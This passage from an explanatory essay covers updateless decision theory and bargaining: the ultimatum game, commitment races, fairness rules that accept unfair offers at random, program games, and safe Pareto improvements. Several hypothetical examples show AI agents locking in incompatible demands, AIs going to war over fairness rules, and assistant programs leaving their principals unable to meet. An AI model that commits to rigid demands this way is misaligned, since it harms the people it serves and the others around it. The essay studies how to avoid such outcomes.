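| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

If every dollar is worth the same, an agent following ordinary UDT pays all five times. Under the bargain, the agent pays twice, because further payments would take too large a share of what it has left after tails.

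This result depends on a disagreement point of $0. Under Demski's 2025 proposal, the disagreement point would be what an agent gets if it updates, which is $500 after either result. Even one payment leaves the agent with less than $500 after tails, so it never pays. But in the version of the game where Omega asks for money on either result, an agent that always pays comes out ahead whichever way the coin lands, so the bargain requires payment. The bargain therefore allows sacrifices for another possible self only as part of an exchange.

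All of this assumes that heads and tails are separate hypotheses. If one hypothesis covers both results, the bargain has only one party, so the agent maximizes its average utility and pays. In Demski's *Coherent Care* (2026), the agent groups possible worlds by what it might turn out to care about, and must choose a policy that can't be improved for one group without making it worse for another. If all worlds are in one group, the agent follows ordinary UDT. If the groups are fine enough, Demski says, it behaves as if it had updated on everything. He allows an agent to refuse Omega if it wants utility only in the real world, because its uncertainty about the toss is then also uncertainty about what it cares about. He says this account is incomplete and that he is unsure of the details.

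The requirement in *Coherent Care* is weaker than the 2025 rule. When heads and tails are in separate groups, paying Omega once is better for heads and worse for tails than refusing. Neither policy is better for both groups, so the agent may choose either. It has to refuse only when the disagreement point is based on updating.

The grouping also determines whether two selfish copies share $100 that a coin toss awards to one of them. If a copy puts winning and losing in one group, it shares, because on the square-root scale sharing averages 7.07 and keeping averages 5. If it puts them in separate groups and starts from what it would do after updating, it keeps everything, because sharing lowers the value of winning from 10 to 7.07. To choose between the groupings, the copy has to decide whether it still cares, after winning, about the case in which it lost.

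## What if two updateless agents commit to different divisions?

A single agent ends up with one policy that all its instances follow, however it groups its possible worlds. Two agents with separate origins choose their policies separately, so each may settle on a division that the other's policy rejects. This can happen in the ultimatum game, where a proposer offers a responder part of $100. They divide the money that way if she accepts, and neither gets anything if she refuses.

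### Two good policies that fail together

In the ultimatum game, a causal responder accepts even a cent because refusing gets her nothing, so a proposer who knows this offers a cent. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* reports that real people usually refuse offers below about 30%, and that proposers mostly offer half. It argues that the refusers are right, since someone who won't take less than half gets half. Yudkowsky likewise says that updateless theories recommend refusing bad bargains in this game.

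As in the argument for paying Omega, the responder judges a policy by its value beforehand. If the proposer predicts her policy and offers the least she will accept, a policy of accepting *t* dollars or more is worth *t* dollars to her.

However, this sum is highest when *t* is $99.99, not $50. The proposer can use the same argument too. If the responder works out his policy and then does the best she can against it, he gets $90 by committing to offer $10. In the table, an agent that "adapts" responds to the other's policy in this way (the proposer's payment comes first):

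| | Responder refuses less than $50 | Responder adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer always offers $10 | $0, $0 | $90, $10 |
| Proposer adapts | $50, $50 | depends on who adapts to whom |

Each commitment can be the best policy given that agent's prior beliefs. Suppose the responder thinks that a fraction *r* of proposers always offer $10 and the rest offer the least she will accept. She expects $50(1 − *r*) if she refuses anything less than $50, and $10 if she accepts $10, so she should refuse if *r* is below 80%. Suppose the proposer thinks that a fraction *s* of responders refuse less than $50 and the rest adapt. He expects $90(1 − *s*) if he always offers $10, and $50 if he always offers $50, so he should offer $10 if *s* is below about 44%. When two updateless agents with such beliefs meet, he offers $10, she refuses, and both get nothing.

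*Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* recommends choosing commitments for both roles at once. An agent that would offer $50 as proposer and refuse less than $50 as responder does well against anyone who has made the same commitments. This works for exact copies that don't yet know their roles, although if every dollar is worth the same to them, any matching offer and threshold gives them $50 on average. A commenter objects that other agents still have to choose a joint utility function, and that they would choose an 80–20 split in the responder's favour if that function favoured it. The commenter adds that a responder facing a machine that always offers 5% should accept even if she is updateless, so updatelessness alone doesn't explain why she should refuse low offers.

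### Committing before thinking

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes what happens when agents notice the advantage of committing early. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their present options came about. Such an agent makes threats when it expects the victim to give in, and gives in to credible threats unless it is worried enough about its reputation. When two such agents interact, the first to commit can largely control what the other does.

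Chicken is the usual illustration. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs:

| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| First driver dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| First driver swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If the first driver visibly throws out his steering wheel, the second does best to swerve, so he gets 5 and she gets 1. If both throw out their wheels before seeing the other do it, they crash. Each driver would choose better after more thought, but one who thinks long enough to discover that the other has already committed can do no better than swerve. Each therefore has a reason to commit early, even though they would do better together if they learned more first.

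Which agent commits first depends on how much each has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not on clock time. An agent can learn about them by reasoning as well as by watching. UDT doesn't determine this order, since two agents can each choose a policy by their prior beliefs without either reacting to the other. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, but a real agent still has to decide how long to think before it makes them. Kokotajlo himself resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and was later glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself.

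*The Commitment Races problem* describes two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies. One counts demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they go to war. The difference between such rules can be small. In the earlier example of A and B dividing $100, the Nash solution gives A $66.67 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives B $38.20. If A and B each insist on those amounts, their demands exceed the total by only $4.87, but both get nothing.

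Agents can also clash because they can't check each other's commitments in time. In an example from *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026), two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can see what the other has done. An AI could make its demand revocable and withdraw it if the other's demand proved incompatible, but then the other AI could exploit it by making a high demand and waiting.

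Kokotajlo argues that even agents that later become intelligent may fail to foresee this conflict, because the race pushes them to commit too early, although he isn't certain that the problem is serious. In 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent could resist the other's influence by not simulating it until after committing. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. He now claims only that his method might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

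### Deciding what to react to

Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that commitment races reflect a general trade-off. An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns can respond well to more situations, but other agents can exploit that dependence. A driver who dares only when the other swerves will never crash, so the other driver can safely dare. Ignoring what the other driver does prevents this exploitation but risks a crash.

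Yudkowsky objected that being updateless doesn't mean fearing information. An updateless agent reacts to each discovery as its earlier self would have wanted, so learning doesn't disrupt its coordination with its other possible selves. It would have a reason to stay ignorant only if another agent punished it for learning and made itself worse off by doing so.

Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn, but replied that it must use its prior to decide which actions should depend on which information, and that no rule for deciding this is right for every prior. Agents with different priors can therefore choose policies that clash, as the proposer and responder did above. Yudkowsky explained in his reply how an agent stays coordinated with itself, but coordinating with another agent is a different problem.

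Soto also questioned the assumption that sufficiently intelligent agents would find a way to coordinate. Greater intelligence makes it easier for an agent to beat a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of itself. Similarly, smarter bargainers can find better ways both to cooperate and to secure a slightly larger share for themselves. Expecting their ability to cooperate to grow faster than their ability to compete requires a further argument.

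One commenter suggested that agents should be updateless about observations but should update on their own calculations. Such agents would never have a reason to avoid thinking, but they would refuse to pay Omega if the coin were a digit of pi that they had already calculated. The commenter was willing to accept that loss. Soto doubted that all other agents would give up the advantage of committing before they calculate. If some didn't, an agent that updated on its calculations could give way to them.

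Another commenter defended open-minded updatelessness. The theory can itself recommend that an agent stop revising its prior if the agent knows of a specific danger in continuing, such as a rival that would exploit it. The commenter thought it would be arbitrary to expect harm if the agent knows of no such danger.

### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

Conflicting policies do less damage if they allow for honest disagreement about what is fair. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, looks for such a policy. Two players who can read each other's source code play a prisoner's dilemma four times. In each round, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Constant cooperation gives them 12 each over the four rounds, and constant defection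 gives them 8 each. If the second player defects once and they otherwise cooperate, the first gets 9 and the second gets 14. Both still do better than under constant defection, but if the first player is known to accept this split, nobody will offer her a better one.

Suppose the first player thinks 12 each is fair, while the second thinks she should get 11 and he should get 13. If she accepts his division, she gives others a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. But Yudkowsky thinks she can safely accept a bargain that gives her 10 and him 11, because he gets less than the 12 he could have had by agreeing with her. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept less than a fair share only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair division. A player could therefore prepare fallbacks such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), with her own payoff listed first, so that each step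 towards a less fair division also gives the other side less.

Yudkowsky later used a randomized version in a work of fiction where children divide twelve sweets. A child who is offered five, when six would be fair, accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7, so the child making the offer, who would keep seven, expects slightly less than six. In a $100 ultimatum game, if the responder thinks half is fair and the proposer wants to keep *k* dollars, the responder accepts with a probability just below 50/*k*. A commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* derives the same limit.

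| Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance, just under | Proposer's average, just under | Responder's average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 83.3% | $50 | $33.33 | $16.67 |
| $80 | 62.5% | $50 | $12.50 | $37.50 |
| $90 | 55.6% | $50 | $5.56 | $44.44 |

The responder always accepts an even split and rolls a die to decide whether to accept less, with the odds set so that the proposer does best to offer an even split. If the proposer offers less anyway, the responder still has a chance of getting something, which she wouldn't have if she always refused less than half. But she has to keep to the plan when the roll means refusing, as Hofstadter's players must after a bad roll.

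Two agents can lose money even when both are sincere. Suppose he thinks he should get $60 and she thinks he should get $50. If he proposes his division, she accepts with a probability just under 83.3%, and they lose about $16.67 on average. If she proposes an even split instead, he thinks she is keeping $10 too much, so he accepts with a probability just under 40/50, or 80%, and they average just under $40 each, losing about $20 in total. The two AIs that disagreed about bullying lose much less. If A proposes to keep $66.67 and B thinks A should get $61.80, B accepts with a probability just under 92.7%, so they get nothing about 7% of the time instead of every time.

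In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Armstrong proposed giving each side what the other thinks it should get. In the sincere disagreement above, he would get $50 and she would get $40, so they would lose only $10. Neither could gain by exaggerating, because a player's idea of fairness would affect only the other's share. A commenter objected that a spiteful player could therefore reduce the other's share at no cost. Under Yudkowsky's rule, claiming too much always costs something, though the penalty can be tiny.

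The same method can deter threats. In the game of chicken above, 3 each is a natural fair outcome. If the first driver has committed to daring and the second swerves with probability *q*, the first gets 5*q* − 9(1 − *q*) on average. This is less than 3 if *q* is below 6/7, so she can swerve almost 86% of the time and still leave him worse off than he would be with the fair outcome. Her average is then about −0.43, compared with 1 if she always swerves and −9 if she never does.

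These penalties deter only agents that respond to incentives. Against a machine that always offers $20, the responder loses $7.50 on average by sometimes refusing. But if she makes an exception for machines, proposers will have a reason to send them.

The method also doesn't determine what is fair. Yudkowsky assumes that the players already have a "magical" solution to that problem. *Cooperative Oracles*, which formalizes his idea, gives each player a set of outcomes that the player regards as fair. A responder who thought she deserved $80 could accept with a probability just below 20/*k*, and the proposer would then do best to offer her $80. The commenter who considered such policies compared them to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player gains if only she adopts one, but both players lose if they both do.

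### Agents that can read each other's code

Many of these arguments assume that agents can predict one another. Computer scientists study an extreme case called a program game, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a program by McAfee for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. With Hofstadter's payments, two players who submit this program get $3 each. If one of them submits anything else, that player faces defection and gets at most $1, so it is a Nash equilibrium for both to submit McAfee's program. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) uses a theorem of mathematical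 logic to obtain cooperation between programs that reason about each other.

The same method supports almost any division. Suppose both players submit a program that accepts a 70–30 split of the $100 if the other player's program is identical and otherwise refuses every deal. Neither can gain by submitting something else, and the same is true for a 50–50 or 99–1 split. Sauerberg and Oesterheld summarize the general results, known as folk theorems. With suitable commitments, players can reach any feasible payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone, which is $0 in this game.

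If one player submits the 70–30 program and the other submits the 50–50 program, the programs don't match and both players get nothing. Reading each other's code therefore lets the players trust each other, but it doesn't settle how to divide the gains. If they already accepted some procedure as fair, they could write it into their programs, even if their positions were unequal.

The agents can also fail to coordinate when they can read all of each other's code. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two AI assistants submit programs to arrange a meeting between their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the programs choose different slots, both principals get nothing. Suppose each side thinks the other's program will probably insist on its own side's favourite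 slot unless it meets a program that never gives way. Each side then submits a program that never gives way, and the principals don't meet. Each program was the best choice given its side's beliefs, but by the time the programs read each other, neither has an instruction to change its demand.

### Making disagreement less costly

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer suggested in 2022 that agents could leave such a disagreement unresolved and agree to make its consequences less harmful. They called such an agreement a safe Pareto improvement. It leaves every agent at least as well off as without the agreement, however they would have bargained. For example, two parties who would go to war over a territory could instead hold a lottery for it, with each having the same chance of winning as in the war.

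*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the idea to someone who can decide which game Alice and Bob will play. Whether they would do better playing chicken or taking a guaranteed $5 each depends on how they would play chicken. But in some cases one game's outcome is always better than another's, so the person choosing doesn't have to predict how either will go.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct such a case by giving the second driver in chicken an option to concede, which gives the first driver 8 and her 0, whatever he does. Nobody expects her to concede, because she always does better by swerving, but conceding produces a larger total than any other outcome. The drivers can use that total if they first play with tokens. Each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and both commit to actions and payments that depend on what the papers show.

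| Tokens | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the original plus 2.5. If the first driver's token is "dare" and the second's is "swerve", the second driver concedes, and the first gets 8 and pays her 3. If both tokens are "dare", they randomize between crashing and swerving so that each gets −2 on average. Since the new game has the same structure as the old one, they have no reason to play it differently. Neither driver can then end up worse off, even if each had been sure that the other would swerve.

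This argument assumes that the drivers can make binding joint commitments, never choose an option that is always worse than another, and play games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) makes a similar assumption about structure, but studies commitments that others can verify afterwards.

The drivers can gain even if neither can concede. In ordinary chicken, every outcome except a crash gives them a total of 6. They can agree that if both tokens are "dare", they will actually swerve and pay an outsider the 24 units this saves. The outsider buys the right to that payment beforehand. If the outsider expects each driver to dare a sixth of the time, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, the right is worth 24/36, or two-thirds of a unit. The drivers split the price and then play with the same incentives as before.

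But they still have to divide the gains. In the game with the option to concede, they could instead add 2 to all the first driver's original payoffs and leave the second's unchanged, or do the reverse. Both are safe Pareto improvements, but each driver would prefer the one that favours them. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Allowing payments made safe improvements more common and more valuable, especially in token games, but it also tended to make choosing between them a harder bargaining problem.

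DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution with programs that can renegotiate. Each program has a default demand. If the defaults clash, each program identifies the improvements it would accept, and the two carry out one that both accept. The programs in the meeting example could then fall back on slot 3. The paper proves that each player expects to lose nothing by being willing to fall back far enough for each to get at least the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome. The proof assumes that the programs can read each other exactly and that each player is certain the other won't punish this willingness. To conclude that players will fall back this far, the paper also assumes that they do so when indifferent.

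In chicken, this guarantees each driver 1 instead of −9. In the ultimatum game it guarantees nothing, because giving all $100 to either player is efficient, so each player's lowest efficient payoff is zero. The paper also shows that its guarantee can't be improved in general, since with some beliefs, players get no more than this minimum.

The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that agents may demand more if they expect disagreement to do them little harm. This can happen in the meeting example when slot 3 is the fallback. A program that insists on its favourite slot gets 3 if the other gives way and 1 otherwise, while a program that gives way never gets more than 1. Both therefore have reason to insist, and they end up with 1 each, when either slot 1 or slot 2 would have given them a total of 4. An agent might reasonably agree to a fallback only if the fallback doesn't encourage higher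 demands, but the agenda leaves open how to define that condition.
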